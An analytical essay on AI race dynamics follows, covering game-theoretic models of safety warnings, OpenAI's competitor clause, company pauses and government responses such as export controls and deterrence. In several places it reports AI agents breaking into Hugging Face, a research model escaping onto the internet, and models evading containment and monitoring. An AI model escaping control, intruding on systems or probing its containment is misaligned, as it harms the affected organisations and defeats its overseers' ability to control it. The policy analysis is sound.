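In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan found that the size of a disaster cancels out of the decision to race when both sides are equally safe. This result depends on the rival deploying regardless of what the developer does. If the rival might respond to seeing the developer stop, the size of the disaster does affect the decision.

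An example with the same payoffs as before illustrates this. Each side is 70% likely to deploy safely, the prize is 100, investment costs 10 and a joint wait is worth zero.

| Loss in a disaster | Chance that the rival stops in response | Value of leading | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0% | −60 | −120 | Lead, by 60 |
| 800 | 0% | −180 | −240 | Lead, by 60 |
| 400 | 40% | −60 | −72 | Lead, by 12 |
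| 800 | 40% | −180 | −144 | Wait, by 36 |

In the first two rows, leading remains better than waiting by 60 when the loss doubles, as Tan found. In the last two rows, waiting has a 40% chance of preventing the disaster, so doubling the loss makes waiting the better choice.

The chance of a response depends on both trust and transparency. If there is an 80% chance that the rival is willing to stop, but only a 50% chance that it notices in time, the chance of a response is 40%. Late in a race, the rival may be about to deploy and have no time to notice anything, in which case the chance of a response is close to zero and Tan's result holds. The result also holds if the rival will never stop, however quickly it notices.

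So Tan's model seems to better describe the last weeks before deployment, and the Fudenberg and Koh models the years before that. Tan similarly argues that inspections slow the race during development but can make its final stage unstable. If that is right, a developer that hopes for a joint pause should seek one early, because waiting for more alarming evidence could leave too little time for anyone to respond to it.

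### Warnings that speed up a rival

A developer that finds a danger can also tell people about it, which could persuade a rival to slow down. But a warning may reveal that the developer has built something impressive.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, an effort to secure important software, because its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used programs. Anthropic restricted access to the model and worked with companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft to protect their systems. Neowin reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Anthropic was using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos.

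*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this case to motivate a model of two laboratories. The first knows whether it has made an important advance and may find verifiable evidence of a danger. It then decides whether to warn the public. A warning proves that the danger is real and helps others defend against it, but doesn't directly reveal whether the laboratory has made an advance. The rival laboratory then decides whether to bring forward its next research effort.

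Proof of the danger in a warning makes hurrying look riskier to the rival who receives it. But the warning also suggests that this rival is falling behind, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects.

#### A worked example

Suppose 60% of laboratories with a dangerous finding have made an advance. By speeding up, the rival gains 10 if the first laboratory has made an advance and nothing if it hasn't, and loses 4 either way, including the risk of an accident. The rival therefore wants to speed up if it thinks the chance of an advance is above 40%. If the rival speeds up, the first laboratory loses 3 if it has made an advance and 1 if it hasn't. The cost of preparing a warning is spread evenly between 0 and 8. A laboratory that issues a warning gets a reward, which includes its own benefit from the defences and any subsidy.

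Suppose the reward is 2. If the rival never responded to warnings, advanced and less advanced laboratories would warn equally often. The rival would then think there was a 60% chance of an advance, and it would want to speed up. If the rival always responded, an advanced laboratory would lose 3 and gain only 2 by warning, so it would stay silent. Only less advanced laboratories would then warn, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up just often enough to keep its belief at 40%, where it is indifferent between speeding up and not.

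Ding's formula for the chance that it speeds up is the reward divided by

3 + (1 − 0.6) × 0.4 × (3 − 1) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4) = 4.6

up to a maximum of 100%. A reward of 2 gives 43%, and a reward of 4 gives 87%.

| | Reward of 2 | Reward of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| Less advanced laboratories that warn | 19.6% | 39.1% |
| Rival's belief that the sender has made an advance | 40% | 40% |
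| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 43% | 87% |
| Times the rival speeds up, per 1,000 dangerous findings | 57 | 227 |

Doubling the reward doubles the number of warnings and quadruples the number of times the rival speeds up. An official who looked only at the published warnings would miss this, because their accuracy and the mix of laboratories behind them would not change. The belief stays at exactly 40% only if every rival has the same costs. If costs vary, it rises a little with the reward, but the rival still speeds up more often.

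#### When warnings make accidents less likely

Suppose a warning lets defenders cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, a rival that speeds up raises it by 4 points, and the first laboratory would lose 25 in an accident. That laboratory's own benefit from the defences is then 0.03 × 25, or 0.75.

Without a subsidy, the reward is 0.75 and the rival speeds up after 16% of warnings. Each warning then lowers the chance of an accident by an average of 2.3 percentage points. If a subsidy raises the total reward to 2, each warning lowers the chance by an average of 1.3 points. If it raises the total reward to 4, each warning increases the chance by an average of 0.5 points.

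Ding shows that unsubsidised voluntary warnings always lower the risk in this model. A laboratory whose only reward is a lower chance of an accident will pay to issue a warning only if the defences reduce the risk by more than the rival's response raises it. A subsidy also pays it to issue warnings that make an accident more likely. A small subsidy can still help by producing more warnings. In the example, a total reward of about 1.7 reduces accidents the most, and rewards above 3.45 do more harm than good.

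The guarantee that a voluntary warning reduces risk is weaker in practice. Publicity acts as a subsidy for warnings, so if Altman was right to call the Mythos announcement "fear-based marketing", Anthropic's willingness to make it wouldn't prove that it reduced the risk. The guarantee also fails if the defences protect the laboratory's own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people. When the reward is very low, there is a second equilibrium in which nobody warns, because everyone expects a rival to treat any warning as a sign of an advance. Ding argues that this outcome is less plausible, since a less advanced laboratory would have the most to gain from warning.

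#### A confidential channel

A laboratory could instead report a danger privately to the people who can defend against it. Suppose a private report reaches fewer defenders, so it cuts the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points rather than 3, and a laboratory that would get a payoff of 4 for a public warning gets 3.75 for a private one.

An advanced laboratory now gains only 0.25 by going public. Since it loses 3 if the rival speeds up, it will go public only if the chance of that is no more than 0.25 ÷ 3, or 8.3%. If the rival sped up more often, all the advanced laboratories would report privately, and a public warning would give the rival no reason to speed up. So the chance that it speeds up after a public warning falls from 87% to 8.3%, even though its belief stays at 40%. Total reports rise from 261 to 477 per 1,000 dangerous findings. In Ding's own example, the chance falls similarly,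 from 61% to 8%.

This assumes the rival never learns of the private reports. Project Glasswing shows how hard that could be to arrange, because Google has software that needs protection and is also one of Anthropic's main competitors.

#### What the model can and can't explain about Mythos

The Mythos announcement differed from the pure warning Ding models because Anthropic also published results showing how capable the model was, so rivals didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from the danger alone. A week later, OpenAI expanded a programme that gave security workers access to its models, but the programme had existed since February. Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans.

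There is better evidence that news of progress can make a company hurry. OpenAI reported that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumours were about an achievement, though, and didn't include a warning.

A warning about an escape attempt may be less likely to provoke a rival than one about hacking ability, because an escape attempt is fairly weak evidence about who is ahead. Models from several companies have broken out of their limits, including models already on sale. In the example, if only 35% of laboratories that found an escape attempt had made an advance, the rival would never speed up, whatever the reward. A developer could reveal even less about its progress by describing how the containment failed and leaving out the model's test scores.

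In Ding's model, the rival can speed up or keep to its plan, but it can't slow down. The model therefore leaves out the main benefit of a warning in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where a higher estimate of the hazard can make pacing possible. If a rival is willing to slow down and a warning gives it a reason to, the case for warning it is stronger than Ding's figures suggest.

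## How companies respond to unsafe rivals

The firms in these models can change their precautions whenever they learn something about a rival. Real companies publish some of their precautions as safety rules, so they have to decide in advance what they will do if a competitor takes less care. OpenAI's rules include a competitor clause, which lets it change its precautions in response to what rivals do.

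### The clause in OpenAI's rules

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to test models for dangerous abilities and choose safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

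OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI has to safeguard it before release. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI has to safeguard it during development as well.

The full clause covers a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that this has happened. It can then adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, but only if it

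- judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

"Develops or releases" is broader than the announcement, which mentions only releases. Criminals can't use a model that a rival keeps in-house unless someone steals it, so such a model is a poor reason to relax safeguards against misuse.

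OpenAI also considers rivals when its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose, based on public evidence of those companies' safeguards. The conditions in the competitor clause, including the public acknowledgement, don't apply to this step. A rival's carelessness could therefore make a release easier to approve without OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI might also overlook precautions that a rival has taken but not made public.

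In May 2026, OpenAI added a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to serve as its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, the company states that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. This test is based on the model's own risk, while the competitor clause is based on how much the model adds to the risk from others. If the world were already dangerous enough, a model could satisfy the competitor clause and still fail the framework's test. OpenAI kept both documents in use, so a rival's carelessness alone shouldn't be enough to justify a release.

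Other companies' promises also depend on competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier promises to pause, and some of the companies it criticised cited their rivals.

### The marginal-risk argument

The reasoning behind such clauses is that a company should consider the risk it adds (the marginal risk) rather than the total risk. If a rival has already released something dangerous, a similar release adds little risk, and holding back gives up sales and influence for almost no benefit.

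This works fairly well for misuse. As an invented example, say there is a 2% chance of a serious AI-assisted attack in a given year if every company guards its models well. If one company releases a capable model without safeguards, attackers will use that model, and the chance rises 8 percentage points, to 10%. If a second company then drops its safeguards on an equally capable model, the chance might rise only another half a point, to 10.5%, because most attackers already have what they need.

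Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro resembles the first company's model in this example. Anyone can download it, Moonshot can't recall it, and it refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. A criminal who has it gains little from another model that is no better at hacking.

But the second model has to be a real substitute for the first. If the second is more capable or easier to use, it will help people who couldn't have carried out an attack before. In September, OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A careless rival's release of a weaker model would not justify releasing Astra without safeguards.

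The argument is much worse for escape risks. An attacker who has one suitable model doesn't need a second, but two models that might escape are two separate sources of danger. If their failures are independent, then

added risk = (1 − rival's chance of disaster) × increase in the company's own chance

Suppose a company's model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster with full safeguards and a 10% chance with relaxed ones.

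| Rival's chance of disaster | Total risk with full safeguards | Total risk with relaxed safeguards | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| 10% | 11.8% | 19% | 7.2 points |
| 50% | 51% | 55% | 4 points |
| 90% | 90.2% | 91% | 0.8 points |

If a rival is as careless as the company would become, the risk the company adds by becoming careless falls only from 8 percentage points to 7.2. That added risk is small only if the rival is already very likely to cause a disaster, and in that case the company's safeguards are not the most urgent problem.

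Failures may not be independent, since the leading companies train their models in similar ways. Suppose there is a 20% chance that current methods have a serious fault. If they do, a model has a 50% chance of causing a disaster with relaxed safeguards and a 10% chance with full ones. If they don't, there is no danger. Each model's overall chance of causing a disaster is then 10% with relaxed safeguards and 2% with full ones, as before. With a careless rival, the total risk is 11% if the company keeps its safeguards and 15% if it relaxes them. Relaxing them adds 4 points, about half as much as when failures are independent, but still far from negligible. The company's model would add no risk only if it failed solely in cases where the rival's model also failed.

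OpenAI lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model, but the competitor clause refers only to the level of safeguards for a kind of ability, so it could apply to both. The condition about overall risk should rule out relaxing safeguards against a misaligned model in almost every realistic case. OpenAI could make this explicit by limiting the clause to safeguards against malicious users.

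A careful company might also help defend against a rival's unsafe model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that well-built AI is likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. That is a reason to keep building AI, but not to weaken its safeguards.

### The downward spiral

Critics objected to the competitor clause as soon as OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). One danger is that if one company lowers its safeguards because of a careless rival, another can then use both as an excuse to lower its own.

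OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far this process can lower safeguards, but the limit may be very low. If three companies' safeguards block 95%, 90% and 40% of harmful requests, a clause like OpenAI's would let the first cite the third and cut its own figure to 50%. The second could then cut to 45%, and the first could cut again to 42%. Neither could go below 40%, because each must stay more protective than the company it is responding to. If the third company released a model that refuses nothing, almost any safeguard would meet that requirement.

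Most of the protection therefore has to come from the condition about overall risk, and the company judges for itself whether it meets that condition. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide. Several honest companies could each find that its own change was too small to matter. For example, if five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 9.6%. A company that lets its chance rise to 3% adds only about 0.9 percentage points. If all five do this, the total rises to 14.1%. A better test would measure the effect of every company in the same position making the same change.

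The public acknowledgement is useful because outsiders can challenge the company's evidence. But other companies also learn from it that one more competitor has lowered its safeguards, which might be the evidence they need to lower theirs.

There is still a reasonable case for a clause that allows a company to weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour. A company that promises to keep its safeguards whatever happens may quietly rewrite the promise when keeping it becomes expensive. A clause with conditions at least commits the company to explain the change. This is a good argument for making changes public, but a company could promise to do that without saying in advance that a rival's behaviour might justify weaker safeguards.

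### What OpenAI did after the July break-in

OpenAI added precautions in the months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It announced its first pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's concern to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and was preparing a new version of its framework.

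In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. If that overhead applied to all of a company's work, and progress depended only on computing power, a year's progress would take a little over 14 months, and a rival that skipped the monitoring would get there more than two months sooner. Race models describe this kind of trade-off between speed and safety, although a company may recover some of the lost time by avoiding another break-in.

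The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed the research model's escape onto the internet. During the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for future training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to document their safety measures before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those in aviation or nuclear power. That standard is still a goal, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

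By November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the company's safety measures for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and its systems automatically stop a job if monitoring detects that the model has gone online. A research job's model output must end within 35 seconds of a stop order.

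OpenAI paused both times without waiting for a rival, which counts against the claim that no company will ever stop first. But the second pause lasted only eleven days, and it is far easier for a company to stop alone for eleven days than for a year. Both pauses also followed problems with OpenAI's own models, so they don't show how it would respond to an escape at another company.

### The September calls and their conditions

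Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, responded to the break-in as if it applied to his company too. In June, he had proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that independent testers examine powerful models and that the government have the power to block dangerous releases. In September, he called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly.

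Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the July break-in showed what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He also wrote that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and noted that less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. In other words, he assumed that what the incident showed about OpenAI's models applied almost fully to other companies' models.

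His plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees | Each company, with Anthropic committing to it alone |
| Set common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support where the law is an obstacle |
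| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | The United States and other democracies, with ways to check compliance |

Anthropic therefore made a unilateral promise to let outsiders watch, but not to slow down. ABC News reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. This access could still help with pacing, because in Fudenberg and Koh's models firms can hold back more easily when they quickly find out what a rival is doing, at least if they have some trust in each other. Evaluators can provide this information only if they are free to tell people outside the company what they see.

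The other three leaders briefly endorsed the essay. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. Berkowitz noted that they had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

OpenAI had been moving this way for a few days. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote on the company's behalf that it would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard, as its framework required. He also wanted the leading companies to set standards together, with or without government support. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had discussed with staff a coordinated voluntary pause, but that agreement with competitors might be difficult.

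#### Whether the companies meant it

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin describes the companies' view as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. But companies in an assurance game would want the same assurance. The difference is that in a prisoner's dilemma, a company would still race even if it were sure its rival was holding back. The September statements suggest that the companies wouldn't. Their financial incentives suggest that they might, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint.

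Critics doubted that the companies were sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. If all companies slow by the same amount, the leader may keep its lead. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their calls for a slowdown were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

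Sacks's test is good because it requires a company to sacrifice something, but it is too strict. A sincere company in an assurance game would refuse to slow down alone. A fairer test would count steps that involve a sacrifice but don't let a rival win, such as admitting evaluators who can report failures. Altman's announcement that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 might also qualify. He said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company, though other reasons could have made a delay attractive.

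#### The condition about China

Berkowitz quotes Amodei as writing that if democratic countries slow down without China, their pacing "will be limited by the lead" that American companies hold. If they slowed more than that lead allows, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

He thinks an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead is roughly the eight months that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the second step of his plan won't give him that much time, so he also needs the third.

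The American lead over China may be larger than a gap in months suggests. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. More computing power lets a country run more automated researchers and experiments at once, so the advantage should matter more as AI does more of the research. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed. If American companies slowed down, a rival that learns partly by copying their models might slow down too, because it would have less to copy.

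Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks much more time is needed. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than any American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

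Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But in his November essay he denies that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wants a race to the top, in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers until competitors adopt the same practices. He admits that this works better for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

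This puts Anthropic somewhere between the two main arguments. It wants to stay ahead of authoritarian states because of what they might do with AI, but wants to influence its American rivals by example. However, developing quickly enough to stay ahead of China also puts pressure on OpenAI and Google.

In the November essay, Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do. He doesn't say what evidence would convince the company, so outsiders couldn't tell when the promise applied.

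#### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a plan that OpenAI published around the start of December. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first check would be about how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open both the exact threshold and how a company would pass.

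The competitor clause lets OpenAI take fewer precautions when a rival is careless, whereas a shared limit would require every company to meet the same standard before going further. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, and says that its own pause hurt it competitively.

OpenAI also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time, to give companies a common measure of progress. A limit on capability needs such a measure, but in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing each other's capability can make a close race more dangerous. Companies should therefore agree on the limit before they publish detailed measurements, or at least at the same time.

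### The antitrust suit

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On 18 September, six days after the calls, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers claimed that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

American antitrust law generally lets each company choose its own pace of development but restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they offer. To customers, an agreement to delay better models could look much like an agreement to sell a worse product. The companies would reply that they were trying to prevent accidents, which could also harm customers.

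Amodei wrote in his essay that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support. ABC News reported that Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because a company can contain its own models on its own initiative, but a shared limit on the pace of development requires other companies to agree.

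The race models suggest a way for companies to hold back without an agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm stops because it sees that the other has stopped and no longer gains by continuing. The legal risk should be lower if each company really decides alone. But companies would find this easier if they could tell each other in public what they intended to do, and the subscribers complained about public statements of that kind. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could make executives less willing to talk, which would reduce trust between companies that already find it hard to cooperate.

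### Whether the companies slowed down

AI progress has shown little sign of slowing so far. On 20 November, METR reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra by early September, and by December Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, under 5 November.

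These facts don't show that the calls had no effect. By September, companies may already have trained much of what they released that autumn. The effect would also be hard to measure so soon. At METR's rate, task length would grow by about 55% in the ten weeks between the calls and the report. At half that rate, it would grow by about 24%. Tests on a few new models could easily miss the difference. Even if progress clearly slowed, measuring the calls' effect would require a comparison with what the companies would otherwise have done, and the companies were speeding up at the time.

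If progress slows, several causes will be hard to separate. Siddiqui reported that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that short of computing power loses less by postponing a training run. Researchers were also resigning in public, Congress was under pressure to act before the midterm elections, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had investors to reassure. OpenAI stated two triggers for its first pause. One was Astra's hacking ability, which would have required stronger safeguards even if no agent had escaped.

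Companies have changed their precautions more clearly than their pace of development. OpenAI trains offline and monitors more of its models' activity. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the rules he wants Congress to pass, which include limits on fully automated self-improvement. These precautions may make fast development safer, but a company can take many of them without slowing down.

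In 2024, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that catching an AI trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop. This is a reasonable prediction because a developer can treat one escape attempt as a fault to fix, and can point to a less careful rival that would carry on.

OpenAI's conduct in May and June of 2026 fits the prediction well, because the company kept testing after staff had noticed that the agents had a message board and internet access. OpenAI paused some training in August, but only after its agents had broken into another company and it had evidence that its next model was more dangerous.

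In September, by contrast, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after the research model escaped, so it responded to similar news in opposite ways within three months. The most obvious explanation is the July break-in, which had shown what could happen after an early warning. But the second escape also came eight days after Altman had publicly agreed to slow down, when carrying on would have been embarrassing. Shlegeris's prediction was too pessimistic if it was about a short pause, but it may still be right about a lasting stop, because training resumed after eleven days.

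## How governments respond to unsafe foreign projects

A company that thinks a rival is careless can change its own plans or warn people, but it has little power over the rival. A government can also cut off a foreign project's supplies, bargain with the state that hosts it, or threaten it. The right response depends on whether the evidence is about the technology or about one project, and on why the project takes few precautions.

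| Option | Evidence that favours it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | The project will stay careless whatever others do, and a lead could be used to protect people from it | The technology is dangerous for everyone, or the project is careless because it is behind |
| Denying chips | The project is years from finishing and depends on imports | It can finish with the chips it has |
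| Sharing safety methods | It underestimates the danger or lacks know-how | It knows the methods and doesn't want to pay for them |
| Negotiating limits | Both governments believe in the danger and can check on each other | One government doesn't believe in it, or could cheat unseen |
| Threatening to disable the project | A disaster is likely and would cross borders, and rebuilding would take years | Nobody can tell whether the project is reckless |

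### Speeding up and denying chips

Governments can spend public money on repairing the software that runs hospitals and power grids, as well as on building more capable models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, other governments could not have recalled it by building a better model. They could only make attacks that used it less likely to succeed. Improving defences faster also protects people from a domestic model that escapes, and it gives the rival less reason to hurry than faster model development would.

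In October 2022, the United States introduced broad controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It justified them mainly by citing China's military uses of AI. The controls applied regardless of how carefully a Chinese company tested its models, so taking more precautions did not improve a company's access to chips or equipment.

Export controls could encourage foreign companies to take precautions if access to chips depended on it. Suppose a precaution costs a company 10 and brings it a benefit of 8, so the company skips it. If taking the precaution and letting inspectors confirm it also gave the company access to chips worth 5, the total benefit would be 13, and the company would accept. The exporting government would give up some of its lead to make its rival safer, which is worthwhile if it fears an accident more than losing the race.

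Without such a condition, a shortage of chips can make a careless project worse. A company with 100 units of computing power might use 90 for new capabilities and 10 for safety. If controls cut its supply to 80, it could drop the safety work entirely and lose only a ninth of its capability research. Controls also become less effective once the target can make its own chips. Asia Times described a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. These commentators had an interest in discouraging controls, but their prediction is plausible, and it suggests that a government should decide early how to use the time it gains from controls.

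### Sharing safety methods

#### Locks on nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, the United States shared the idea behind a nuclear safety device with the Soviet Union but kept the designs secret. The device, called a permissive action link, is a lock that stops anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons stationed in NATO countries, where allied troops had access to some of the bombs. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

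The Soviet Union later fitted its own devices to prevent unauthorised use. But Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to control their officers, so the speech may have made little difference.

Later cases went less smoothly. In the 1990s the US government refused a Chinese request for help with such locks. After the attacks of September 2001, it spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its weapons but withheld the locks, as David Sanger and William Broad of the *New York Times* reported in 2007. American officials worried that supplying them would break the law, and Pakistani officials suspected that American equipment would contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. A Chinese laboratory might have a similar suspicion about an American monitoring tool. Publishing the code would partly solve this, because the laboratory could inspect and rebuild the tool itself.

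The comparison between bomb locks and AI safety methods fails in two ways. First, containment has to hold against a model that may be searching for gaps, which a bomb doesn't do, and a published description of the containment could end up in that model's training data. Second, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so sharing it could help a rival catch up, whereas a lock adds nothing to a bomb's power. Reports of containment failures and tests for escape attempts reveal much less.

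#### Peer reviews after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and public opinion turned against nuclear power even in countries with quite different reactors. In May 1989 nuclear operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). In the early 1990s it began peer reviews, in which a team of engineers from other operators spends two or three weeks at a plant, watches the staff work, and gives the managers a confidential report on what to improve. By the end of 2009 WANO had reviewed every operating commercial nuclear power plant at least once.

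Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over those years, but stricter regulators and Western aid to Soviet-designed plants probably also contributed. The reviews had a serious gap, because they focused more on how staff ran a plant than on whether its design could survive a disaster. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant belonged to WANO when a tsunami overwhelmed the plant's defences in March 2011. WANO then widened the reviews and made them more frequent.

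AI companies would find this kind of peer review harder to copy. A Hungarian power plant and a French one mostly sell to different customers, so their engineers have little use for each other's secrets. AI companies sell to the same customers, and a visiting expert could learn how a competitor trains its models, so independent evaluators would make better reviewers than a rival's staff. Nuclear engineers also broadly agreed on what a well-run plant looked like, while AI researchers still disagree about how to test whether a model will try to escape.

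Nuclear operators cooperated partly because an accident at one plant could turn voters against all the others. AI companies may not have the same reason to care about a foreign competitor's precautions, because it applies only if the public would blame the whole industry for that competitor's accident.

### Negotiating limits

Peer review and shared methods do not limit how fast each project moves. A limit on speed or capability could reduce the danger much more, but it requires each government to believe that the technology is dangerous and that the other will comply. A government's own laboratories provide the most useful evidence of the danger, because foreigners cannot have invented it. Accusing a country's companies of carelessness may make its officials less willing to accept that the danger is real, since they will want to defend the companies.

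Governments can begin by requiring each other to report accidents. The Soviet government took two days to publicly admit the Chernobyl accident, and by then workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. In September 1986 states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident if the radiation could cross its borders in dangerous amounts. The convention lists the facilities it covers and the facts a country must report, such as the time, place and probable cause.

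An AI convention would need its own trigger. It could be a model gaining access to outside systems without permission, or copying itself to a machine its developer doesn't control. A trigger that required proof of harm would not have covered AISI's own incident in July, which was informative because it showed the behaviour before anyone got hurt.

### Threatening to disable a project

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a deterrence policy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would sabotage any rival's attempt to get far ahead in AI on its own, and the expectation of sabotage would deter them all from trying.

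Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rivals have reason to intervene against careful and careless projects alike, because a state that builds superintelligence could either dominate everyone else with it or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals could begin by spying, then covertly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the computers or the power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. To keep a dispute from turning into a war, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and accept some inspection. They think the threat of sabotage already provides a rough form of deterrence, because data centres are large and vulnerable.

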